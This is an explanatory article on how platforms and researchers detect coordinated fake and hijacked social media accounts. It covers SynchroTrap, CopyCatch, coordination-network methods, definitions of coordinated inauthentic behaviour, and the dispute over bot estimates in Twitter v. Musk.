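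The system then discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. Facebook's security team chose this cut-off because almost all accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. Facebook sent CAPTCHAs to large groups of accounts and cancelled their coordinated actions, whereas staff at Tuenti inspected suspicious accounts one by one. To avoid undoing what the owner of a hijacked account had done, Facebook cancelled an action only if that action matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster.

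### When strangers look coordinated

A wider time window or a lower threshold catches more campaigns but also starts to connect people who have never met. Suppose Dana and Emil each like four pages in a week, and the only one they share is the page of a football club that has just won a cup final. Dana likes it at 8 p.m. and Emil at 11 p.m. With a one-hour window, they have no matches, so their similarity is 0. With a five-hour window, they have one match and their similarity is 1 ÷ (4 + 4 − 1), or about 0.14, which would connect them at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.5.

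The same settings would connect thousands of other fans who liked the page that night. Each fan needs only one similar partner to join a cluster, so they could all end up in the same one. The 200-account minimum filters out coincidences within a family or a small office, but not those caused by a popular event.

Accounts that do very little are especially hard to judge by similarity. If Dana and Emil had liked nothing else that week, their similarity would be 1 and no threshold could separate them. SynchroTrap's filter therefore also considers how many actions an account has performed, so it can miss fakes that an operator uses only once or twice.

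Shared IP addresses carry a similar risk, since colleagues may log in from the same office at nine every morning. Most addresses in Facebook's login data had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Facebook kept the time window and thresholds it used confidential. Cao and colleagues tested windows from ten minutes to five hours and thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 but published only the effect on running time, so outsiders can't tell how close ordinary users came to being flagged.

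### More than two million accounts in a month

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. The table gives the results by type of action. Facebook's security team measured precision by inspecting random samples of the flagged accounts.

| Action | Object compared | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Also caught by other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
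| Page likes | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 175,000 |
| Instagram follows | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 66,000 |
| App installations | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Photo uploads | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Logins | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 12,000 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the system wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts in the month, a tiny fraction of Facebook's users.

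However, Cao and colleagues don't report how many accounts the security team checked. If the team checked only 100 of the accounts caught through logins and found them all malicious, up to about 17,000 of the accounts caught that way could still be innocent. The reviewers may also have relied on the same evidence as the detector. If they called an account malicious because it acted in step with the rest of its cluster, their agreement would be weak evidence that the clustering was right.

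There is stronger evidence that SynchroTrap found accounts other methods had missed. Facebook's existing tools, which mostly looked for abrupt changes in activity, had caught only 13% of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged that month from likes, follows and logins. The paper also counts all 284,000 accounts flagged from app installations and photo uploads as new, but Facebook had no dedicated defence for those actions to compare with SynchroTrap.

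Friendship links would have exposed only some of these accounts. The researchers ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendship graph, leaving out accounts that other defences had already stopped. About 40% of the accounts caught through logins were at the bottom of the ranking, compared with about 15% for each of the other Facebook actions. Some accounts caught uploading spam photos ranked near the top. Accounts with many real friends are useful for spreading spam, and attackers can hijack them.

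Hijacking seems to have been common. When the security team classified accounts caught installing rogue apps, it attributed 43% to malware, 21% to owners whom attackers had tricked, 29% to fake accounts and 7% to other causes. These percentages match 6, 3, 4 and 1 out of 14, so the sample may have been very small. But even if only half of the accounts were hijacked, identity checks at sign-up would not have stopped that half, because real people had opened those accounts.

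Later checks did not always help either. For each type of action, SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts a second time. Some were back in use after someone completed a CAPTCHA or text-message check. That person could have been the attacker or a rightful owner who did not know that somebody else was also using the account.

### CopyCatch and pages liked in lockstep

Facebook was already using an earlier system, CopyCatch, against fake likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n accounts that all liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within a set period. The period can start at a different time for each page, so the group might like one page in January and another in July. The paper's example uses 20 accounts, five pages and one week, but Facebook keeps its actual limits secret. A looser version lets each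 account miss a few of the pages.

CopyCatch searches outward from randomly chosen likes, because checking every possible group of accounts would take far too long. From each starting like, it collects other accounts that liked the same page at about the same time. It then looks for further pages that many of these accounts liked together, shifts the time window for each page to cover as many accounts as possible, and drops accounts that no longer fit. It repeats these steps a few times for each starting like, and runs hundreds or thousands of these searches in parallel.

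These limits would greatly reduce the number of likes a seller could deliver by using every account for each new order. With 1,000 accounts and 100 customers' pages, the seller could deliver 100,000 likes without the limits. Under the example limits, the first four pages could get 1,000 likes each, but the other 96 could get only 19 each before the accounts formed a suspicious group, for a total of 5,824 likes. After that, the seller could add fewer than 20 likes per page per week.

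A cleverer seller could probably do better by using a different mix of accounts for each page. Finding the best mix is a version of a graph problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which still had no general solution in 2013, so the best evasion strategy is hard to calculate. But a seller only needs a strategy that makes money.

Facebook investigated 22 randomly selected clusters from February 2013 and concluded that all involved fraudulent likes. Fake accounts were the source in only five clusters, malicious browser extensions in 13, and malware, stolen passwords and social engineering in the other four. The sample is small, but it supports SynchroTrap's finding that a coordinated group often consists of real people's accounts. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent likes and stopped them from liking pages for a month, so some victims of malware were penalised too.

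CopyCatch relies on a user being able to like a page only once. People log in many times from the same address, and the computation CopyCatch needs grows exponentially with such repetition. SynchroTrap can handle repeated actions because it compares accounts in pairs, but its clusters are harder to interpret. Two accounts in a SynchroTrap cluster may be connected only through a chain of others, whereas every account in a CopyCatch group has liked most or all of the same pages.

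### What synchrony misses

Neither system can detect a fake account that acts alone. SynchroTrap also excludes groups below its minimum size, and it can miss very rapid attacks in which each account takes too few actions to compare. Facebook used other tools for those.

An operator can also spread actions over more time or more IP addresses. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even if an attacker has unlimited accounts. With w time windows in the detection period, they prove that the number of accounts that can act on one object without being caught is below

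w! ÷ [(w/2)! × (w/2)!]

for even w. With their own example values, a one-hour window and a one-week period, w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is no limit in practice. Their economic argument is more convincing. Slower campaigns miss customers' deadlines, and additional machines cost money.

After the first month, the number of accounts caught through page likes and Instagram follows fell, then settled at around 100,000 a week. The researchers suspect that attackers ran short of accounts or paused their campaigns. The number would also have fallen if some sellers had learned to vary their accounts' behaviour.

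Nobody could measure SynchroTrap's recall, the share of malicious accounts it caught, without a list of all the malicious accounts. A second detector can sometimes provide an estimate. For example, if Facebook's other tools had found 350,000 accounts with fake likes and SynchroTrap had caught 175,000 of them, its recall might be estimated at 50%. Facebook kept the real totals confidential. The estimate would also assume that the two detectors miss accounts independently, which is doubtful when one looks for sudden changes and the other for sustained coordination.

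Beutel and colleagues ran CopyCatch 20 times from different starting points. After the eleventh run, an average of only 13% of the accounts it caught were new, so the search had probably found most of the groups that met its definition. It may still have missed many fake likes. Beutel and colleagues note that it can be impossible to know whether a user honestly liked a page.

The number of accounts flagged can also depend heavily on how strictly researchers define synchrony. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for accounts under common control on a platform for AI agents. Its test for more than ten accounts posting in the same thread within five seconds flagged only 27 of 174,458 accounts, while its test for duplicated text flagged 80,960. Reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of 200 accounts flagged by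 at least one of the study's four tests, but the recall is again unknown.

### Group detection since 2014

Later work tried to catch groups that hide their coordination or have not yet acted. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, introduced FRAUDAR, which is designed to detect fraudsters who mix fake actions with normal ones or use hijacked accounts. In a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follow links, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-selling services.

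LinkedIn researchers focused on registration. Their 2015 paper, *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*, notes that a fake account with a believable name and profile can look legitimate by itself. They therefore trained a classifier to judge whole clusters of accounts.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a case where registration data mattered. Facebook removed more than 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. Meta believes their operators were letting them age so scammers could use them later. SynchroTrap would have had no likes or uploads to compare, but scripts had created the accounts in bursts and given them impossible Hindi names, one roughly equivalent to "SSSSS KKKKK".

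Shared devices can still expose active accounts. Meta also removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Many posts contained coded strings that probably helped the operators track their campaigns. Meta gives no error rate for either removal, so outsiders have even less evidence for judging accuracy than they had with SynchroTrap.

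Researchers outside the platforms have no such device data, but they can still compare the times of public posts, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) does.

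## Coordination networks: from known state campaigns to fan communities

Outside researchers can look for patterns besides timing in public posts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* gives a general method for turning almost any public trace into a co-action network, with SynchroTrap as a special case. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies it to retweets, hashtags, links, similar text and images.

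### From shared items to groups

The researchers first guess what independent users would rarely do alike, such as posting the same images or using the same hashtags in the same order, and use that guess to choose which trace to compare. They drop accounts with too little activity to compare, then build a table of how often each account shared each item, with a row for each account and a column for each item.

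To make rare items count for more than popular ones, as the British election study did, the method can multiply each count by a weight:

weight = log(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that shared the item)

TF-IDF, a weighting that comes from document search, gives more weight to items that fewer accounts shared. Among 10,000 accounts, an item that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, while an item that only ten shared has a weight of log 1,000, or 6.9.

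The next step compares the rows in pairs by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ a_i b_i ÷ (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

Here a_i and b_i are the two accounts' weighted counts for item i. The result is 1 if the accounts shared the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they shared no items.

Suppose Mira and Tom each retweet two posts, one that 5,000 accounts retweeted and one that only ten did. The popular post has a weight of 0.69 and the rare one 6.9. If Mira and Tom have only the popular post in common, their similarity is 0.69² ÷ (0.69² + 6.9²), or 0.01. If they have only the rare post in common, it is 6.9² ÷ (0.69² + 6.9²), or 0.99. Without the weights, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

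Many pairs of accounts overlap a little, so researchers discard weak links and treat each group that remains connected as potentially coordinated. A common rule keeps a fixed share of the links, such as the heaviest 0.5%, but it keeps just as many even when nobody is coordinating.

The alternative is a null model, which simulates what the accounts would do if they acted independently. One could shuffle the table many times and keep a link between two accounts only if their real similarity is higher than in nearly all the shuffled versions. The paper left this for future work.

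Some traces are suspicious enough to need no filter. Twitter let users change their handles and take ones that others had given up, so the researchers linked accounts that had used the same handle at different times. One group of six accounts had shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and tried to collect political donations from both sides.

### The White Helmets and a gun-control app

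One of the paper's case studies concerns the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation targeted by disinformation during the Syrian civil war. The researchers compared the retweets of 11,669 accounts, left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, and kept the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts. They highlight two of the resulting groups, one that retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets and one that retweeted messages against them.

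The researchers also checked accounts by hand and report high precision for this case. They explain that any account that had many retweets in common with others was suspicious in that context. The check is therefore rather circular, because the evidence used to put an account in a group was also used to confirm that it belonged there.

Another case study looked for identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 US midterm elections. It considered accounts with at least five tweets and five different hashtags in a day, and linked two accounts if their sequences for that day were the same. The largest group on 22 October had 404 accounts, which had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app, part of a campaign for stricter gun laws, sent President Trump a tweet whenever someone died from gun violence.

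The app published text on behalf of its users, so the tweets were automated and coordinated, but the accounts may well have belonged to real people who had signed up to support the cause. If so, an identity check would have confirmed that the owners were real, but the app would still have posted the tweets.

### Testing the traces on state campaigns

Twitter made a more independent test possible when it released the tweets of accounts it had suspended and linked to governments. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used campaigns from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, and a combined set from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Its controls were ordinary accounts that had discussed similar topics in the same periods.

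With the thresholds from earlier studies, the average ROC-AUC was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the trace, so some traces were no better than guessing. Using the labels to choose the best thresholds raised the range to 0.52–0.72.

Luceri and colleagues also tried a statistical filter like the one used in the British election study. The filter keeps a link only if it is unusually heavy for the accounts it joins. The table shows the averages across campaigns.

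| Trace | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same retweets | 85% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Same hashtag sequences | 69% | 28% | 0.35 |
| Same links | 66% | 29% | 0.33 |
| Fast retweets of the same users | 69% | 22% | 0.27 |
| Similar text | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Campaigns differed widely, which the averages don't show. Before filtering, the network of fast retweets seems to have included 71% of the Cuban campaign's accounts but only 11% of those from Egypt and the Emirates. The network of shared links included 94% of the Russian accounts and 44% of the Cuban ones. Someone looking for an unknown campaign can't tell in advance which kind of coordinated behavior it will show.

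Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the five networks, linking two accounts if any trace linked them. They then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with many links to other well-connected accounts. A campaign account may resemble many others only moderately, so it can have many links that are each too weak to survive a filter. Ranking accounts instead of filtering links raised precision by 42 percentage points on average, with similar recall. On the merged network, the average F1 was 0.76.

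These precision figures depend heavily on the mix of accounts. Campaign accounts made up 39% of the data for Egypt and the Emirates (240 of 610) but less than 1% for Venezuela (33 of 3,898). Averaging precision across such different base rates gives little information about precision on a whole platform.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, compared 20 detection set-ups on 26 campaigns. They found that methods relying on one type of trace, such as shared retweets, fail when a campaign does not leave that trace. Shared retweets did not reveal the Iranian campaigns. Their own method keeps four types of trace separate and gives more weight to actions that are close together in time. It ranked first on a measure of precision that ignores trivially small groups. For the F1 score, they picked the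 group that best matched the campaign by using the labels, which an analyst investigating an unknown campaign would not have.

Even with the right trace, the result depends on how close in time two actions must be to count as coordinated. According to *Setting the clock* (2026), using a longer time window may identify more campaign accounts but can also link them to unrelated users who repost the same content later.

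The labels have problems too. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) built a control group for each of the 26 campaigns from other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days. If a campaign used #crypto, its control group could include a network of cryptocurrency spammers. A detector that correctly found this network would have those accounts counted as false positives, so measured precision can be too low. Measured recall is probably too high, because the data contain only campaigns that Twitter had already caught, by methods it did not fully disclose.

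### Changes in an account's behaviour

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* tests a signal that does not depend on accounts sharing any items. The researchers write an account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a pause. A second string records whether posts contain text, links, hashtags or images. They then cut the strings into segments and measure how much the segments differ.

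One of their measures uses file compression. If two segments contain the same patterns, they take up hardly more space compressed together than one does alone. The researchers sort the differences between an account's segments into ten ranges for actions and ten for content, which gives 20 numbers. A classifier then labels the account based on the labelled accounts with the most similar numbers.

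People's behaviour usually changed moderately from one segment to the next. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose. On collections of labelled bots and humans, the method had an F1 of 0.86, which is good for so few features but lower than the 0.92 of Botometer version 4, which used more than 1,000.

It had a clearer advantage on 32 state campaigns, where the researchers compared it with three methods based on coordination:

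| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 89% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Synchronised activity | 64% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Same hashtags | 46% | 81% | 0.56 |
| Same retweets | 43% | 71% | 0.53 |

Half of the accounts in this test belonged to campaigns, so a program that flagged every account would have had a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. The hashtag and retweet methods did worse than that on average. But the retweet method's F1 was 0 in nine campaigns and 0.99 in two, which again suggests that it works only when a campaign relies on retweets. The retweet method also did better than the behaviour-change method on a botnet run with a language model.

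The comparison favours the new method because that method learned from labelled accounts. The researchers held out one account at a time and trained the method on the others, so the training data included the rest of that account's campaign. The result shows how well the method can find the remaining members of a campaign that a platform has already partly discovered, which is useful but easier than finding an unknown campaign.

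The equal numbers also make precision look higher than it would be in practice. Suppose the method classifies 88% of both kinds of account correctly, and 100 out of 10,000 accounts belong to a campaign. It would flag 88 campaign accounts and 1,188 others, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts would be part of the campaign.

### Dense groups without a campaign

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, carried out the kind of statistical test that earlier work had left for the future. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they measured the average time between the two accounts' actions. They then compared it with 100 simulations in which the accounts did the same things at random times. If none of the simulated gaps was as short as the real one, the p-value was 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. They combined the p-values for all the items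 a pair shared and turned the result into a score:

score = −log p − 1

Independent pairs average 0, and more closely synchronised pairs score higher. Whether a coordinated group stands out depends on its size as well as its scores. For small groups, a standard test that is fast enough to use in practice can detect k accounts among n if the average score within the group is above

√n ÷ (k − 1).

To be detected among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1 (a typical p-value of about 0.14), while a group of 11 needs an average of 10 (about 0.00002). Small campaigns therefore have to be far more synchronised for this test to find them. The formula assumes that pairs are independent and that all members coordinate equally, so it is only a rough guide to real campaigns.

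The results also depended on what the researchers counted as chance. One null model spread each account's actions evenly over the period it was active, which made daily routines and simultaneous reactions to the news look like coordination. Another drew the times of an account's actions from everyone's actions on the same item, so a rush to share a viral post counted as chance. Across 199 combinations of campaign and trace, the first model predicted easy detection in 81% and the second in 36%.

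Iannucci and colleagues achieved a median F1 of 0.62 using reposts of the same posts, higher than any earlier method on these campaigns. However, they had told their program how many campaign accounts to look for.

They also found unusually dense groups almost everywhere. Under the null model that allowed for viral posts, 100 of the 199 combinations had no measurable signal from the campaign. The program still found a significantly dense group in 87 of them, but only 40 of the 100 groups it returned contained more campaign accounts than expected by chance. When the researchers combined all the traces, the median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on the null model, so most of the accounts in these groups were controls. Some of these controls could have belonged to campaigns that Twitter had missed, but a dense group is not enough to identify a state operation.

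The simplest null models separated campaign accounts from controls best, and Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is partly due to the data. Seckin and colleagues' data include the full history of each campaign account but at most 100 posts from each control account, on selected dates. A detector may therefore be picking up differences in how the researchers collected the accounts, as happened with TwiBot-20. Such differences could also have helped the behaviour-change method, whose controls had similarly sparse histories.

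Controls can overturn a conclusion about who is working together. Luceri and colleagues had seen signs of possible cooperation between different countries' campaigns. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), by some of the same researchers, included ordinary accounts as controls and found no statistical evidence of the cooperation that earlier studies had suggested.

### Fans, activists and paid trolls

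Accounts that a detector correctly identifies as coordinated may be neither automated nor deceptive. K-pop fans, for example, produced more than six billion tweets in 2019 and once organised to reverse Twitter's removal of the late singer Kim Jong-hyun's account, according to Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online communities. Graphika gives no error rate for detectors on fan accounts, but detectors would probably flag them because fans post often, at the same time and with the same hashtags, to make a song or a cause trend.

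Giving common items less weight does not stop fan communities from looking coordinated. If 200 fans among 10,000 accounts use a hashtag that nobody else uses, the hashtag's weight is log(10,000/200), or 3.9, more than five times that of an item shared by half the accounts. The fans look suspicious because outsiders do not share their interest. Eigenvector centrality does not help either, since each fan resembles many others and so scores high.

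Activists can look the same. The pensions campaigners in the British election study formed a tight group, and people in social movements deliberately use the same hashtags to draw attention to their cause. A null model that allows for viral posts might keep a detector from flagging fans who all react to a new video, but not fans who agree to post at eight o'clock. The detector would be correct that the second group is coordinating, but that wouldn't show that they are bots or that someone is paying them.

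Troll farm employees write posts by hand, so a perfect bot detector would classify their accounts as human. Similar wording or timing can still expose them, especially if they work from the same instructions. An identity check could catch an employee who runs several accounts, but it couldn't catch a troll farm whose employees each use only one.

Campaigns may also be getting harder to tell apart from ordinary enthusiasm. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) found that simultaneous posts mostly had unrelated content in its 2016 data but were concentrated within particular narratives in its 2024 data. People who care about the same story also tend to post about it at the same time, so the 2024 pattern is weaker evidence of central control than a burst of posts on unrelated subjects.

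In their 2025 comparison, Iannucci and colleagues conclude that separating malicious coordination from grassroots activity requires a human analyst. An analyst can look at who started a campaign and whether the accounts have believable histories, but some evidence, such as payments and shared devices, is not public.

### "Coordinated inauthentic behaviour"

Facebook tried to capture this distinction in a rule. It introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, while announcing further action against Russia's Internet Research Agency. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces how the definition changed. The first version covered groups of pages or people who worked together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. The 2019 version covered accounts, pages, groups or events that worked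 together to deceive users or the company, and required fake accounts to be "central to the operation".

Both versions of the rule allow fans to openly promote a singer, however closely they coordinate, and prohibit a troll farm with invented personas, even if it uses no software. The definition is less helpful when real people post under their own names but hide that they are being paid. This could count as misleading others under the 2018 wording, but it does not fit the 2019 wording unless fake accounts are central.

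Critics object that the category leaves out harmful coordination by authentic users, as well as coordination that is neutral or beneficial. In 2021 Facebook added "coordinated social harm", which applies to networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. The new policy covers the first case, but applying it means judging whether a network causes harm, which a graph of shared links or retweets cannot show.

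Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, warn that enforcement can produce false positives and silence activists, and that platforms lack transparency about how they apply their rules. Activists who are wrongly removed have little basis for contesting the decision if the platform keeps its evidence secret.

Some researchers prefer to measure degrees of coordination instead of dividing users into coordinated and uncoordinated groups. The British election study did this by raising the threshold for links step by step and tracking which users remained connected. Those who stayed connected at high thresholds were more strongly coordinated than those who dropped out early.

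Scoring coordination on a scale avoids having to defend a single threshold and can separate a group's tightly organised core from its casual supporters. It also suits political campaigns, in which a few organisers may plan every post while many supporters join in occasionally. But the scale measures only how alike people act, so a well-organised fan club could easily score higher than a troll farm whose staff deliberately vary their posts.

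## Twitter v. Musk: counting the bots on a whole platform

Advertisers and investors mostly want to know what share of a platform's users are fake, not whether a particular account is. In 2022 Elon Musk cited that share as his reason for trying to get out of buying Twitter. He had agreed on 25 April to pay about $44 billion and had waived due diligence, the buyer's usual inspection of a company. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he saw support for Twitter's claim that fewer than 5% of its users were false or spam accounts. Four days later he put the share at 20% and said it could be much higher. He tried to cancel the purchase on 8 July, and Twitter sued him in Delaware to make him complete it.

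Twitter's actual claim was narrower. Its annual report for 2021 estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU) in the last quarter. *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff's Verified Complaint* (2022), which Musk and his holding companies filed in response to the lawsuit, gives the definition of mDAU. An account counted on a given day if it logged in and used Twitter through the website, an app that could show ads, or a paid product. The daily average that quarter was 217 million, so Twitter's estimate allowed for up to about 10.8 million false or spam accounts. Twitter added that it had used "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

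### How Twitter made its estimate

Twitter first removed the fake accounts it could find. In its complaint, it said it suspended more than a million suspicious accounts a day on average. To estimate how many fakes remained, people then reviewed a random sample of about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter, from those counted as mDAU. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, the Delaware judge, McCormick (2022), also gives a sample of 9,000 accounts for the last quarter of 2021.

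Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, described the reviews in a series of tweets on 16 May. More than one person reviewed each account, using public data and private records that Botometer did not have, such as the account's IP address, phone number and what it did when it was active.

How the reviewers defined spam is less clear. Twitter gave Musk's team a six-page document on its definition and the factors reviewers considered. According to the Musk Parties, the document did not explain how many factors an account had to show, what instructions reviewers received or how often Twitter overruled them. Twitter's filings mention "spam, malicious automation, and fake accounts". SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter's Many Fake Accounts* notes that the company allowed bots that posted weather reports or lines from literary classics. An automated account therefore did not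 necessarily count as false or spam, and a scam account presumably counted even if a person ran it by hand.

Musk's lawyers called the process "shockingly thin" because the 100 accounts sampled each day were less than 0.00005% of daily users. Musk tweeted on 13 May that the sample was just 100. Earlier that day, Twitter had explained the quarterly total to his team at a meeting he chose not to attend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Spam Frustration Was 'Confusing' to Ex-Twitter Executives* (2026).

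### Sampling error and labelling error

The complaint about sample size was the weakest part of Musk's case. For a random sample of n accounts in which a share p are fake, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n].

For a sample of 9,000 accounts, 5% of them fake, the margin of error is 0.45 percentage points. For the 100 accounts reviewed in a single day, it would be 4.3 points. The formula leaves out the number of users on the platform because a random sample of 9,000 is about as informative for 217 million accounts as for one million. If 10% of mDAU had been fake and the reviewers had made no mistakes, a result below 5% would have been nearly 16 standard errors too low, which practically never happens by chance.

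The margin of error does not cover mistakes by the reviewers, however. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They can adjust the result with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is equivalent to the formula for correcting a raw count of flagged accounts but uses specificity, or 1 minus the false positive rate:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

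In the earlier example, a detector with 90% recall flagged 9.25% of accounts, which gave a true bot share of 5% assuming a specificity of 95%. If the specificity is 93%, the true share is only 0.0225 ÷ 0.83, or 2.7%. A larger sample would not reveal which specificity is right.

The same applies to human reviewers. The table shows what the true share would be if Twitter's reviewers had labelled 5% of the sample as false or spam.

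| Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' specificity | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 98% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 99% | 6.8% |
| 45% | 99.5% | 10.1% |

For the true share to be 10%, the reviewers would have had to miss at least half of the fakes. That is a high error rate for people who could see phone numbers and IP addresses, but it is possible if many operators disguised their accounts well. Having several people review each account does not help if a fake is good enough to fool all of them.

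The Musk Parties had some evidence that reviewers missed fake accounts. They said Twitter's executives knew that the company had later found some accounts to be false or spam after reviewers had judged them real. They also pointed out that more than 14 million accounts suspended in the first quarter of 2022 had counted towards mDAU in that quarter. Because mDAU is a daily average, those accounts would have made up about 6% of the 229 million mDAU only if all of them had been active every day. If each had been active on three of the 90 days, they would have added about 470,000 to the average, or 0.2%; at 45 days each, they would have added 7 million, or 3%.

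Twitter's executives argued that the company caught spam so quickly that the effect was trivial, but its own data give some reason to doubt this. In the last quarter of 2021, Twitter suspended more than 13 million accounts that had counted towards mDAU that quarter. Over 4.7 million of the accounts it suspended in that period had already counted in the quarter before. If fakes typically lasted three days, only about 3% of them would have been active in both quarters. However, some of the long-lived accounts may have belonged to real people before they were hijacked, and Twitter also suspended accounts for reasons other than spam.

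Musk's lawyers argued that Twitter should have sent the sampled accounts an email, a text message or a CAPTCHA. Replies would have confirmed that a person was behind some of the accounts, but would not have given a count of fakes. If 5% of the sample were fake and 80% of the real users but none of the fakes replied, 24% of the accounts would not have replied, and about four in five of those would belong to real people. Anyone running spam accounts by hand could also have passed the test.

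### The estimates from Musk's side

Musk's team used Botometer to score accounts in the "Firehose", Twitter's feed of all public tweets and likes, during the first week of July 2022. The team classified 33% of the visible accounts as false or spam. Only about 30% of mDAU tweeted, retweeted or liked anything publicly, so the team multiplied 33% by 30% and concluded that at least 10% of mDAU were false or spam. It called this a conservative minimum because it assumed every silent account was genuine.

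The assumption about silent accounts was generous to Twitter, since some of them could have been fake followers that never post. But the calculation also took Botometer's classifications of the visible accounts as correct. The counterclaims' description of the analysis gives no threshold or error rates, and without them the team's figure of 33% of visible accounts is compatible with either side's position. If 5% of mDAU were fake and all the fakes were visible, they would make up 17% of visible accounts. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 24% of the real users would flag 33% of visible accounts, as Musk's team found. Botometer had made errors of that size before, such as flagging 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa. If the detector still caught 80% of the fakes but wrongly flagged only 5% of real users, the same 33% result would mean that 37% of visible accounts,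 or 11% of mDAU, were fake.

Botometer also detects automation, so it could flag permitted bots that Twitter did not count as spam. Some visible accounts were also not part of mDAU. Twitter objected that the Firehose included tweets from accounts that its systems had caught and excluded from mDAU for that day. Twitter's definition of mDAU also seems to exclude bots that posted only through the programming interface.

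Other analysts working for Musk arrived at different figures. The Israeli firm Cyabra had caught his team's attention in May by announcing, based on public data, that 13.7% of Twitter accounts were fake. With the Firehose data, it estimated 11% of all users, with about 80% confidence, according to Duffy and Fung, in *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter*. Cyabra's chief executive said the firm could not estimate the share of mDAU. He also said its algorithm would probably flag his own grandmother, who posts at unusual hours and jumps between topics. Another firm estimated 5.3%, with 90% confidence. These confidence levels are hard to interpret because the published figures have no range.

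Twitter's lawyer told the court that the 5.3% and 11% estimates dated from early July, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022). Musk terminated the deal at about that time, saying the share was "wildly higher" than 5%. A report dated 18 July from the firm CounterAction put the spam rate for monetizable accounts at 10% to 14.2%, depending on the measure. CounterAction worked with Emilio Ferrara, who helped produce the 2017 estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots.

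| Estimate | Fake share | Share of what | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late 2021 | Under 5% | mDAU | Human review of 9,000 accounts |
| Cyabra, May 2022 | 13.7% | Accounts on Twitter | Machine learning on public data |
| Cyabra, for Musk | 11% | All users | Machine learning on Firehose data |
| Another firm, for Musk | 5.3% | User base | Not public |
| Musk Parties, July 2022 | 33% | Accounts that posted or liked | Botometer |
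| Musk Parties, July 2022 | At least 10% | mDAU | 33% × 30% |
| Musk Parties, July 2022 | About 14% | mDAU that saw ads | Botometer result and Twitter's ad data |
| CounterAction, July 2022 | 10–14.2% | Monetizable accounts | Firehose data |

The 14% figure seems to come from dividing the same number of fake accounts by only the accounts that saw ads. About 29% of mDAU saw no ads, and 10% divided by the remaining 71% is 14%. This calculation assumes that all the fake accounts saw ads.

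Musk later testified that his impression of the bot problem came from using Twitter. His 20% figure came from neither Botometer nor Cyabra. What he saw could have been consistent with Twitter's estimate. If fakes were 5% of mDAU and 17% of visible accounts, and each posted four times as often as a real visible user, they would write 44% of the posts. Someone with 100 million followers would probably see even more posts from fakes, because scammers target replies to celebrities.

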